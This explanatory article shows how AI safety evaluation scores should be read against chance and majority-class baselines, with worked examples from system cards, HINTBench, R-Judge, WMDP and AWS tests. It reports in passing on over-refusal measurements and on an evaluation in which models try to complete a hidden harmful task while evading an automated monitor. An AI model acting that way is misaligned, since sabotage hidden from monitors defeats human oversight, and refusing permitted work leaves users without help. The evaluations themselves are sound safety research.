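# Reporting AI safety evaluation results against chance and majority-class baselines

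## What a safety score measures and why it needs a baseline

AI developers and outside evaluators test models for dangerous knowledge, harmful behaviour and resistance to misuse. They usually report each test as one figure, such as a percentage correct or a refusal rate. Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts, each recording one session with an AI agent, and 50 of them contain something unsafe. The developer builds a detector for unsafe transcripts and reports that it is 95% accurate. A detector that never flags anything would also be 95% accurate, because it would be right about the 950 safe transcripts and wrong only about the 50 unsafe ones.

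The developer's 95% is a raw score, meaning the reported figure before any comparison. To interpret any raw safety score, a reader needs a baseline, which is the score that a named procedure without the ability under test gets on the same items. That procedure might guess at random or give the same answer every time. If the baseline is close to zero, a reader can interpret the raw score almost on its own. For the detector above, the baseline is also 95%, so the detector did no better than a procedure without the ability.

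### System cards and their readers

Many of these figures reach the public through system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's tests and safeguards at release. OpenAI says that its cards "describe safety metrics at launch" (quoted in Tom's Guide, *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, runs past 200 pages and covers topics ranging from biological weapons to interviews with the model about its own welfare. Some of this work is tied to regulation. For example, Anthropic engages outside testers under a compliance framework that covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

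Developers also revise system cards after release. OpenAI has amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) several times since 3 September, once to correct health-test results from a misconfigured run. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), OpenAI lowered a biology score in the card from 61.6% to 59.2% on 30 October because the original run had web search on and the runs for the comparison models did not.

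OpenAI uses the evaluations in its system cards as one input to its deployment decisions. People outside the companies read the cards too. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reads them for details of method. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns them into trading cards so that people can compare models and find gaps in the reporting. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi worked through OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, and tried to skip whatever looked the way he expected. Such readers can rerun few of the tests, some of which OpenAI bases on its own users' conversations, so they have to rely on the published score and whatever the developer chose to report with it.

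### Three kinds of result

Safety reports include results from multiple-choice questions, binary judgements, and behavioural tests scored by pass rate. A system without the relevant ability would score points in a different way on each.

Tests of hazardous knowledge often use fixed options. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for biology and drug development, lists a multi-select virology test alongside open-ended questions about laboratory protocols. Someone who knows no virology can still guess some of the options correctly, which is much harder when the answer must be written as a paragraph.

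The way refusals are scored matters as well. OpenAI also gave GPT-Rosalind-6 a test of biological-risk knowledge that it had developed with the firm Gryphon Scientific, and the model declined 9.4% of the questions. Taking the model's most frequent answer over 32 tries, OpenAI counted 78.3% correct. The figure rose to 85.0% when every refusal counted as a correct answer, as Infobae reports. Only the second figure exceeds the 80% that OpenAI treats as indicating high capability. OpenAI counts refusals this way to estimate knowledge that safety training may conceal, which seems reasonable for a cautious upper estimate. But under the same rule, a model with no knowledge of biology could score 100% by refusing every question.

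In a two-way judgement, the system decides whether an item belongs to a class, such as whether a transcript is unsafe or a message is an attack. *HINTBench* (2026) tests this kind of judgement on 400 unsafe and 136 safe records of what AI agents did. Developers also use such systems in their products. Anthropic runs classifiers that block risky exchanges with Claude Fable 5.1, and it accepts that they will keep blocking some benign ones while it works to reduce false alarms.

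A pass rate measures how often a model behaves as intended, for example by refusing a request or completing a task. A person, a fixed rule or another model grades each response. In the Transparency Hub, where it summarises its system cards, Anthropic (2026) reports a test of Claude Haiku 5.5 on 61 prohibited requests to a coding agent, such as writing malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted security requests, with ten runs of each. The model refused 84.3% of the prohibited requests and helped with 98.9% of the permitted ones. A model that always refused or always complied could not achieve both scores. For a separate set of 112 harmful computer tasks, Anthropic reports only the refusal rate, 82.6%, which is lower than the 100% that a model refusing everything would score.

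On a benchmark of deliberately difficult conversations, OpenAI's main figure is the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI separately checks for over-refusal, which is declining harmless requests. The two goals can conflict. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks most often among the models compared, and refused malicious ones least often.

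When passing a test means completing a difficult task, a system that does nothing scores zero, so a high score is informative even with little other context. A low score is harder to interpret. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model tries to carry out a hidden harmful task without being caught by an automated monitor. When the monitor couldn't see the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic attributes this partly to the monitor and partly to Haiku 5.5 often declining to try, so the 6% reflects both willingness and ability.

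### The two-by-two table

Two-way judgements show most plainly what a single figure leaves out. Return to the 1,000 transcripts and call the detector that never flags the silent detector. Now add a working detector, which finds 30 of the 50 unsafe transcripts and wrongly flags 60 of the safe ones. Every transcript falls into one of four cells:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
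| Unsafe | 30 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Safe | 60 (false positives) | 890 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures are calculated from these four counts. Their names vary by field, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) gives several of the synonyms in brackets here.

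- Accuracy is the share of all transcripts that the detector labels correctly: (30 + 890) / 1,000 = 92.0%.
- Recall (sensitivity, true positive rate) is the share of unsafe transcripts that it flags: 30 / 50 = 60.0%.
- Specificity (true negative rate) is the share of safe transcripts that it leaves alone: 890 / 950 = 93.7%.
- Precision (positive predictive value) is the share of its flags that are right: 30 / 90 = 33.3%.
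- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out as twice the true positives divided by the sum of that number, the false positives and the false negatives: 60 / (60 + 60 + 20) = 0.43.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity: (60.0% + 93.7%) / 2 = 76.8%.

The silent detector has no positives of either sort, 50 false negatives and 950 true negatives. Side by side:

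| Measure | Working detector | Silent detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 95.0% |
| Recall | 60.0% | 0% |
| Specificity | 93.7% | 100% |
| Precision | 33.3% | undefined (no flags) |
| F1 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 76.8% | 50.0% |

The working detector is more useful for finding unsafe transcripts. Of the 90 transcripts it flags, 30 are unsafe, while 90 drawn at random would contain four or five. Yet it is less accurate than the detector that flags nothing. Compared with that detector, it gains one correct label for each unsafe transcript it catches and loses one for each false alarm, so its accuracy is lower by (60 − 30) / 1,000, or three percentage points. A detector can be more accurate than one that flags nothing only if more than half of its flags are right, no matter how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

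The other measures also have gaps. F1 ignores true negatives, so it would stay at 0.43 if the test included 9,000 more safe transcripts and the detector correctly left them all unflagged. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of items that belong to the class in question. If the working detector kept the same recall and specificity on 500 unsafe and 500 safe transcripts, its precision would rise from 33% to about 90%. Its accuracy would fall to 76.8%, while the silent detector's accuracy would fall from 95% to 50%. With the same recall and specificity on live traffic where one transcript in 1,000 is unsafe, fewer than one in a hundred of the working detector's flags would be right.

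This is why some researchers also test models on a rebalanced test set. In *HINTBench*, unsafe records outnumber safe ones by about three to one, which favours any model that tends to answer "unsafe". The researchers drew 136 of the 400 unsafe records at random, combined them with the 136 safe ones, and repeated this with five random seeds. Kimi-K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still scored highest, with F1 averaged over the two classes above 82 out of 100, so a bias towards "unsafe" had not produced their high scores. Most of the guard models, which are built to screen for unsafe content, scored below 50, roughly the score expected from coin-flipping.

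A table like the one above also describes only one setting of a detector. Most detectors give each item a score and flag those above some threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall but also causes more false alarms. Researchers often show this trade-off across all thresholds with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the share of safe items wrongly flagged. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* warns that such curves can mislead when one class is rare. In the example above, the working detector wrongly flags only 6.3% of safe transcripts, which looks small on a curve, but two out of three of its flags are wrong.

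Road-safety research has the same problem, since fatal crashes are rare. *Adapting a Large Language Model Crash-Severity Pipeline to Tennessee* (2026) used a language model to predict crash severity and reported weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each class in proportion to the class's size. On a random sample, the model scored 81.8% overall but only 17.4% F1 on fatal crashes. The second figure is uncertain because the test set contained just ten fatal crashes, but a gap like this is expected when a class has so little weight in the average. Weighted F1 also hardly separates the two detectors on the 1,000 transcripts, at 93.1% for the working one and 92.6% for the silent one. For this reason, *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), also on crash severity, reports balanced accuracy and recall on the rare classes alongside plain accuracy.

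### Human and earlier-model baselines

In AI reports, "baseline" often means the score of humans or of another model, rather than the score of a system without the ability. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), for example, lists "human & model baselines" among the methodological details it records for each company.

A human baseline is how well people perform on the same task. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a general-capability test made up of interactive puzzles, with a baseline for how efficiently people act in it. An earlier-model baseline is a predecessor's score. The GPT-6 Astra card, for example, compares results on protections for teenagers with "the GPT-5.6 Sol baseline". These comparisons show whether the system does as well as a person and whether it has improved, but not what a system that cannot do the task would score.

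Suppose an earlier version of the working detector found 20 of the 50 unsafe transcripts and wrongly flagged 80 safe ones, for an accuracy of 89%, and that a careful human reader reaches 98%. A developer could then truthfully report that the new version is three percentage points more accurate than the old one and is approaching human performance, even though the silent detector is more accurate than both versions.

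An earlier model's score also depends on how the developer chose the test items. OpenAI built its benchmark of challenging conversations around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. For one set of jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model ignore its safety training, it used attacks designed to work on past GPT models. OpenAI notes that the lower refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on these prompts are therefore expected. Part of a new model's lead on such a test comes from this selection, and readers cannot tell how much. They also cannot rely on the score in the older model's own card, because OpenAI cautions that policies, graders and datasets change between cards and that the scores are generally not comparable.

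An unchanged score can be interpreted in different ways. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but thezvi interpreted this as losing ground because he expects evaluations to become more misleading as models advance.

Comparing a model with an earlier one works best when both are tested on the same items and the developer reports results for both prohibited and permitted requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 66.6% of the prohibited coding requests, and Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3%. That increase alone could mean only that Haiku 5.5 refuses more readily. But Haiku 5.5 also helped with 98.9% of the permitted requests, up from 88.7% for Haiku 4.5, so it distinguishes the two sets of requests better than its predecessor did.

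## The chance level of a test

Guessing is the simplest procedure that doesn't require the ability under test. A test's chance level is the expected score, or the average over many repetitions, of a procedure that picks among the allowed answers at random. A single run will usually score a little above or below this average. The definition must also specify how the procedure picks, because two random procedures can get very different scores on the same items.

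### Coin flips and informed guesses

In the earlier example of 1,000 transcripts, 50 of them unsafe, a guesser who flips a fair coin for each transcript is right about half of the unsafe ones and half of the safe ones. The expected accuracy is therefore 50%, and it would be the same for any mix of safe and unsafe transcripts. With k options, a uniform guesser picks the correct one with probability 1/k, whichever option it is.

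If the guesser knows that 5% of the transcripts are unsafe and labels a random 5% of them unsafe, the expected accuracy is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5%. In general, guessing in proportion to the label shares has an expected accuracy equal to the sum of the squared shares. On HINTBench's 400 unsafe and 136 safe records, the coin flipper would average 50% and the proportional guesser 62.1%.

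Neither guesser reads the transcripts, so the accuracy of either can be called chance. A detector with 85% accuracy on the 1,000 transcripts is far above chance by one definition and below it by the other. The two definitions give the same chance level when the classes are equally common. In multiple-choice tests, the correct answers are usually spread evenly over the positions A, B, C and D, so "chance" can safely mean uniform guessing.

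### Chance levels by answer format

| Answer format | Random procedure | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Two options | Uniform guess | 50% |
| Four options | Uniform guess | 25% |
| Ten options | Uniform guess | 10% |
| Select all that apply, five options, credit only for the exact set | Any non-empty set equally likely | 1 in 31 (3.2%) |
| Select all that apply, credit for each option separately | Coin flip per option | 50% |
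| Free-text answer to an open question | Any random answer | Near 0% |
| Ranking by score (area under the ROC curve) | Random scores | 0.5 |

When a test mixes items with different numbers of options, its chance level is the average of 1/k over the items, where k is the number of options an item has. If half the items have four options and half have eight, uniform guessing scores 18.75% on average, not the 16.7% you would get by dividing 1 by the average of six options.

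The chance level of a select-all item depends on which sets of options a guesser draws from. Five options form 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty sets, which gives the 1 in 31 above. *MUSEBENCH* (Fan, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models interpret the intent behind films, visual art, stage works and games, and each of its select-all items has two to four correct answers. On a four-option item, a guesser has a 1 in 15 chance of being right when drawing from all non-empty sets, and a 1 in 11 chance when they know the rule and draw only from sets of two to four options.

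The marking rule matters even more. On the items about games, the video model LongVU selected 91.65% of the correct options and reached an F1 of 67.64%, partly because it selected too many options. It selected exactly the correct options on only 1.72% of items, while Fan and colleagues' random baseline scored 6.37%.

An open question offers no list to pick from, so a random answer is almost never right. *STEER-ME* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2025) gave models microeconomics problems with and without options. On profit maximisation, GPT-4o chose the right option 33.2% of the time when it could see the options while reasoning, and 27.1% when it saw them only after reasoning. Without options, no model tested exceeded 10%. The 33.2% is more than three times that, but guessing among the options would already score 25%. Some open questions have few plausible answers, though. If a question can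 only sensibly be answered yes or no, its chance level is close to 50%, even when the model has to write out a sentence.

The area under the ROC curve is the usual measure of how well a detector's scores rank unsafe items above safe ones. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly drawn safe one, with ties counting as half. Random scores rank the unsafe item higher half of the time, so their area is 0.5 at any base rate.

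The 1,000 transcripts contain 50 × 950 = 47,500 such pairs. The working detector from the earlier example gives only two scores, flagged and not flagged, so many pairs tie. It orders 30 × 890 = 26,700 pairs correctly and ties on 19,600, which count as half. Its area is therefore (26,700 + 9,800) / 47,500 = 0.768, the same as its balanced accuracy. Researchers sometimes prefer the area under a precision-recall curve when unsafe items are rare. Random scores get an area of roughly the base rate, here 0.05, so the chance level varies between datasets.

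### Adjusting accuracy for guessing

Suppose a test-taker knows the answers to a share s of the items and guesses uniformly among k options on the rest. The expected accuracy A is then

A = s + (1 − s)/k.

Solving for s gives the chance-adjusted accuracy:

s = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

A blind guesser gets 0 on this scale on average, and a perfect test-taker gets 1. Someone who is wrong every time gets −1/(k − 1), or about −0.33 with four options. The formula is a special case of the skill score, which can use any baseline in place of 1/k.

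Examiners used the same correction long before language models, by deducting 1/(k − 1) of a mark for each wrong answer. With four options, a blind guesser on average gains one mark on one question in four and loses a third of a mark on each of the other three, for a total of zero. The average score per question is A − (1 − A)/(k − 1), which simplifies to (kA − 1)/(k − 1). Dividing top and bottom by k gives the formula above.

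On a test of 100 questions with 60 right and 40 wrong, the two calculations agree:

| Options | Chance level | Marks under the examination rule | Chance-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60 − 40/1 = 20.0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 25% | 60 − 40/3 = 46.7 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 10% | 60 − 40/9 = 55.6 | 0.56 |

The examination rule and chance-adjusted accuracy give different results when someone leaves questions blank. The examination rule deducts nothing for a blank, while plain accuracy counts it as an error. On a 100-question test with four options per question, 60 right, 20 wrong and 20 blank gives 53.3 marks out of 100 under the examination rule, but a chance-adjusted accuracy of 0.47. Language models sometimes decline to answer, so the choice between the two measures can change their results by several points.

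The adjusted figure is not literally the share of answers that a model knows. A test-taker who can only rule out two of four options on every item will score 50% on average, which adjusts to 0.33, without knowing a single answer outright. The adjustment doesn't change how models rank on a single test where every item has the same number of options, so it is most useful for comparing results across formats.

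### The adjustment in recent benchmarks

In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) trained models to recognise text written by versions of themselves with less precise weights. Qwen3-32B scored about 61% when picking the right text out of two and about 60% when picking out of three. Adjusted for chance levels of 1/2 and 1/3, these nearly equal scores become 0.22 and 0.40. When the model saw a single text and had to name one of three precision levels, it scored about 38%, or 0.07 after adjustment. Izawa and colleagues average the adjusted scores of the three formats into one figure.

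*Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to compare medical tasks of increasing difficulty. Llama3-70B's adjusted score was 63.7% on multiple-choice questions from the MedQA exam set, 41.8% on reworked versions of those questions (some of them true-or-false), and 17.8% on diagnosing patients from hospital records. On a true-or-false task, an adjusted 41.8% corresponds to a raw 70.9%, so raw accuracies would have hidden part of the decline.

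In MUSEBENCH, single-answer items have four to eight options, and Fan and colleagues adjust each item by its own 1/k before averaging. A wrong answer then loses a third of a point on a four-option item and a seventh on an eight-option one. Fan and colleagues also report results for random guessing, which scores 13.55% overall, 0.02% on the adjusted single-answer measure and 6.04% on exact sets for select-all items. The video model TimeChat scored 14.42% overall, which is close to chance, but this figure combines an above-chance result on single-answer items (7.79% adjusted) with a result well below chance on select-all items (0.34%).

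The name of the adjustment varies. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, call it Cohen's kappa, although kappa usually bases its chance term on how often each label occurs. Other researchers report raw scores with the chance level beside them, as Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) do in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*. This adds one number per test and lets readers do the subtraction themselves.

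### Repeated tries

Evaluators often run a model several times on each item, and the rule for combining the runs can change the chance level. If an item has k possible answers and counts as solved when any of n independent guesses is right, a guesser solves it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. For a four-option item, this is 25% with one guess, 44% with two, 76% with five and 94% with ten. For an exact-set item, where a single guess has a 1 in 31 chance, it is 28% with ten guesses.

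If a model answers a four-option question ten times, averaging the ten scores leaves the chance level at 25%. Scoring only the most frequent answer also gives 25%, because a uniform guesser is equally likely to choose any option most often. OpenAI scored the most frequent of 32 answers in the biological-risk test of GPT-Rosalind-6.

Counting any success among ten attempts makes sense when the user can check which attempt worked, as with a program that either runs or crashes. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a factual question about a pathogen can't easily tell the right guess from the nine wrong ones. A high any-of-ten score on a four-option test is therefore very weak evidence of how much a model could help such a person.

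### Tests of hazardous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for knowledge useful in making weapons. Every question has four options, and the paper gives the chance level as 25%. It counts 4,157 questions, while *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, nearly 500 fewer in total. On the chemistry questions, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 25% for uniform guessing and scores from 58.6% to 78.2% for the models it compares. Those scores become 0.45 to 0.71 when rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. Some WMDP questions have flawed answer options, which can raise a model's score even if it doesn't know the subject.

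SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, 101 of them without images. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the multiple-response version, in which a model must identify all the correct statements among 4 to 10. A guesser who is equally likely to choose any non-empty set of statements has a 1 in 15 chance (6.7%) of getting a four-statement item right and a 1 in 1,023 chance (0.1%) on a ten-statement item. The chance level of the whole test lies between these figures and depends on how many items there are of each length.

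On the text-only questions, Reflection AI reports 52% for its Beam model and 21.1% for human experts. The experts' score would be below chance on WMDP, but here it is at least three times the chance level. The exact-set rule keeps the score low, since someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, gets a six-statement item entirely right only 26% of the time. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes its model as roughly on par with the experts on these questions, which probably means a raw score near 20%.

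A low chance level also makes large relative improvements possible. Zhang and colleagues found that access to language models raised novices' scores about fourfold on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, another multi-select test. On a four-option test, a novice who started at chance could improve fourfold only by answering every question correctly.

In most evaluations, a score near chance is a disappointment for the developer. After unlearning, which means removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model, it is the intended result. Li and colleagues developed a method called CUT that pushes a model's internal activations on hazardous topics towards those of a novice while keeping its other activations close to the original. They then tested two models on WMDP and on MMLU, a general-knowledge test that also has four options. The adjusted figures are calculated from their raw scores:

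| Model | Biology, raw | Biology, adjusted | Cybersecurity, raw | Cybersecurity, adjusted | MMLU, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 0.54 | 42.9% | 0.24 | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3% | 0.06 | 24.9% | 0.00 | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 0.68 | 45.8% | 0.28 | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9% | 0.08 | 29.2% | 0.06 | 69.0% |

CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score from 65.5% to 29.3%. Random guessing would score 25%, so CUT removed 89% of the model's lead over chance. Without the chance level, a reader might conclude that the model kept almost half of its biology knowledge, since 29.3 is 45% of 65.5. The model's general score barely changed, although the model also lost much of its harmless knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

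The target is 25%, not 0%, because a model can score far below chance only by telling right answers from wrong ones and avoiding the right ones. If a model scored 5% on four-option items, a user could discard its answer, pick at random among the other three options, and be right about 32% of the time.

A score near chance doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because a model may hold information that doesn't show in its answers. Li and colleagues therefore also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct option from a model's internal activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance. An automated jailbreak also failed to recover the answers from the unlearned Yi-34B, but the researchers tried it on only one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt.

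### Models that do not guess uniformly

One objection is that language models don't guess uniformly. Across 28 models and 1,407 single-answer items with five or more options, Fan and colleagues found that models picked position A 30.9% of the time, while the correct answer was there 15.9% of the time. Models also decline questions or give replies that aren't among the options. A model that declines a fifth of four-option items and guesses at random on the rest will score 20% on average, so 25% seems to be the wrong baseline for it.

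Position bias doesn't change the chance score if the options are shuffled properly. When the correct answer is equally likely to be in each of k positions, a model that always picks A is right 1/k of the time, and so is one that picks A twice as often as B, as long as its choices are unrelated to where the correct answer is. The bias affects the score only when the answer key is uneven too. If A were correct on 40% of items, a model that always picked A would score 40%.

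Shuffling the options does not correct for how models react to an option's wording. Sánchez Salido and colleagues replaced the correct answer to every question with "None of the other answers". GPT-3.5-Turbo's raw accuracy on English MMLU questions fell from 66% to 9%, far below the 25% expected from uniform guessing. They suggest that models had learned in training that this kind of option is rarely correct. Raman and colleagues used a similar placeholder, but made it correct on only 1 in n of the questions with n options, so that always choosing it scores the same as guessing.

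People can also score below chance. When Ying and colleagues asked participants whether short statements were supportive, the participants agreed with the benchmark's labels 45% of the time, where chance is 50%. In this case, the labels are more likely to be at fault than the participants. Participants gave one statement labelled "unsupportive" an average rating of 69 out of 100, where 100 meant definitely supportive.

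Chance level is a fixed point on a test's scale, not a prediction of what a model that doesn't know the answers will do. A score well below it is a reason to look for avoided options, refusals or bad labels. Evaluators can reduce the effect of refusals by forcing a choice. Li and colleagues took as the answer whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability, so a refusal could not lower the score. Where Raman and colleagues had access to the model's probabilities, they also scored only the valid options, and they report how often the model's top choice was not one of them.

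## Majority-class and shortcut baselines

It is usually possible to beat random guessing without reading the items. On the 1,000 transcripts, a coin flipper averages 50% accuracy and the silent detector gets 95%, although neither looks at a transcript. In a multiple-choice test, the wording of the options can reveal the answer without the question. Both problems produce baselines above chance, so a score well above chance can still show very little.

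### Constant answers

A model that always predicts the same class has an accuracy equal to that class's share of the test items. The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the most common class, which is the highest any constant prediction can reach.

With k classes, the largest class makes up at least the average share of the labels, 1/k. Always giving the majority answer therefore beats uniform guessing whenever the classes are uneven. It also does at least as well as guessing in proportion to the label shares. On HINTBench's records, always answering "unsafe" is right 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.1% for proportional guessing.

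No procedure that ignores the items can beat the majority-class baseline on average. Any such procedure amounts to giving answer i with some probability qᵢ. If pᵢ is the share of items in class i, the expected accuracy is the sum of qᵢpᵢ. That sum is a weighted average of the class shares, so it can't exceed the largest share, which is the majority-class baseline's accuracy.

Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of always predicting the majority class. A constant answer gets every item right in one class and none in the other, so it scores 0.5 regardless of the class proportions.

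### The F1 of always answering "unsafe"

F1 favours a different constant answer. Developers usually calculate it for the "unsafe" class, so a detector that never flags anything scores 0, while one that flags everything can score much higher.

Take a test of N items, of which a share p is unsafe. Flagging everything produces pN true positives, (1 − p)N false positives and no false negatives. F1 is then

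F1 = 2pN / (2pN + (1 − p)N) = 2p / (1 + p).

| Unsafe share p | F1 of always answering "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

Flagging everything also gives the highest F1 of any strategy that ignores the input. If a fraction p of a large test is positive, a detector that flags a random fraction q of the test has a precision of about p and a recall of about q. Its F1 is therefore about 2pq/(p + q), which rises with q. On a balanced test, coin-flipping scores 0.50 and flagging everything scores 0.67, so a detector with an F1 of 0.60 does better than coin-flipping but worse than flagging everything.

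The baseline for F1 can therefore come from the less common class. On the 1,000 transcripts, always answering "safe" gives the baseline accuracy of 95%, while always answering "unsafe" gives the baseline F1 of 0.10. The working detector's accuracy of 92% is below the baseline, but its F1 of 0.43 is well above it. Averaging F1 over both classes, as HINTBench does, caps the score of a constant answer at 0.5, because it scores 0 for the class it never predicts.

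### The R-Judge audit

R-Judge is a benchmark in which a model reads stored records of AI agents at work and judges whether each record is unsafe. Its main metric is F1. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran R-Judge and three benchmarks that test how models act, including AgentHarm, on models released in 2024 and 2025. Their copy of R-Judge has 571 records, of which 301 (52.7%) are unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 0.690 by the formula above.

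Twenty-one models gave enough readable verdicts to score. Five of them had an F1 between 0.30 and 0.57, lower than that of the constant answer, although Wang and colleagues describe all five as able to distinguish safe from unsafe records. The published rates are enough to identify three of the five. The description fits Mistral-Nemo and GPT-4.1-nano, which have balanced accuracies of 0.63 and 0.59, but it overstates the ability of Claude 3 Haiku, whose balanced accuracy of 0.51 is barely above the chance level of 0.50.

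F1 also hides differences among the models above the baseline. Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.702 for o3-mini. For Llama-3.1-8B they publish only specificity and balanced accuracy, but we can calculate F1 from those. Recall is twice the balanced accuracy minus the specificity, or 2 × 0.52 − 0.04 = 1.00. The model therefore flagged practically all 301 unsafe records and about 259 of the 270 safe ones, for an F1 of 602 / (602 + 259), or about 0.70.

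| | Always "unsafe" | Llama-3.1-8B | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0 | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Recall (calculated for the two models) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Records flagged, of 571 (calculated for the two models) | 571 | about 560 | about 174 |
| Precision (calculated) | 53% | 54% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.690 | 0.70 (calculated) | 0.702 |

The two models have about the same F1 score, but Llama-3.1-8B flags nearly every record, while o3-mini misses almost half of the unsafe ones but is nearly always right when it flags one. Developers who would rather review every record than miss an unsafe one can do that without Llama-3.1-8B.

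Specificity on its own has the opposite weakness, since a model that always answers "safe" gets a perfect 1. The choice of measure also affects how closely R-Judge appears to track MMLU. Across 20 models, the rank correlation with MMLU scores was 0.76 for F1, 0.71 for balanced accuracy and 0.16 for specificity. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the full two-by-two table and not relying on F1 alone when true negatives matter. They ran each model only once, so small gaps between models may not reappear in repeat runs. The 0.690 is exact for these 571 records because it depends only on the labels.

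### Balanced test sets

One remedy is to build a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items. The majority-class baseline then drops to 50%, and plain accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud-computing company, did roughly this in its Deception Benchmark, released in September 2026. Models must say whether a piece of code is vulnerable or safe. The safe samples contain the pattern of a real vulnerability along with something that makes it harmless, such as a network rule that blocks the attack. AWS's *The state of AI for security* gives the number of scored samples as 9,695, about half of them vulnerable, and notes that a model labelling everything vulnerable would score about 50%. AWS tested 12 models with a direct request for a verdict and with a second prompt. According to Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test*, the second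 prompt had the models prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw. These are some of the results:

| Model and prompt | Accuracy | Safe code wrongly flagged | Vulnerable code missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, direct | 52.2% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, direct | 53.8% | 95.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, proof of exploit | 75.8% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.4, proof of exploit | 77.7% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
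| Claude Opus 5, direct | 77.3% | 41.5% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, proof of exploit | 79.3% | 24.9% | 16.8% |

With the direct prompt, Mistral Large gives the same answer for nearly every sample, which is easy to see because the test is balanced. If 90% of the samples had been vulnerable, the same behaviour would have produced 90.1% accuracy.

Most of Mistral Large's small lead over 50% comes from class imbalance. The model caught every vulnerable sample and correctly labelled 1% of the safe ones, so its accuracy should be p + 0.01(1 − p), where p is the vulnerable share. Setting that equal to its accuracy of 52.2% gives a p of about 51.7%. A baseline that always answers "vulnerable" would therefore score about 51.7%, half a point below Mistral Large.

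Even when the classes are balanced, a model can get a fairly high F1 by always giving the positive answer. Always answering "vulnerable" would score 0.68 on AWS's set, which is nearly balanced, as is R-Judge.

### The base rate in use

A balanced test also says little about how a detector will perform where unsafe items are rare. AWS treats error rates below 10% on both safe and vulnerable code as the minimum for production use, and no configuration it tested met both conditions. Suppose a detector sits exactly at that limit, catching 90% of vulnerable samples and wrongly flagging 10% of safe ones. Here is how it would do on 100,000 samples, first with half of them vulnerable and then with 1 in 1,000:

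| | Half vulnerable | 1 in 1,000 vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable samples | 50,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 45,000 | 90 |
| Safe samples | 50,000 | 99,900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 5,000 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 90% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Majority-class baseline | 50% | 99.9% |

The detector and its accuracy are the same in both columns, but precision falls from 90% to below 1% because there are now 999 safe samples for every vulnerable one. For half of its flags to be right at the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag only 90 of the 99,900 safe samples, a false-alarm rate of 0.09%. That is about a hundredth of the rate AWS would accept.

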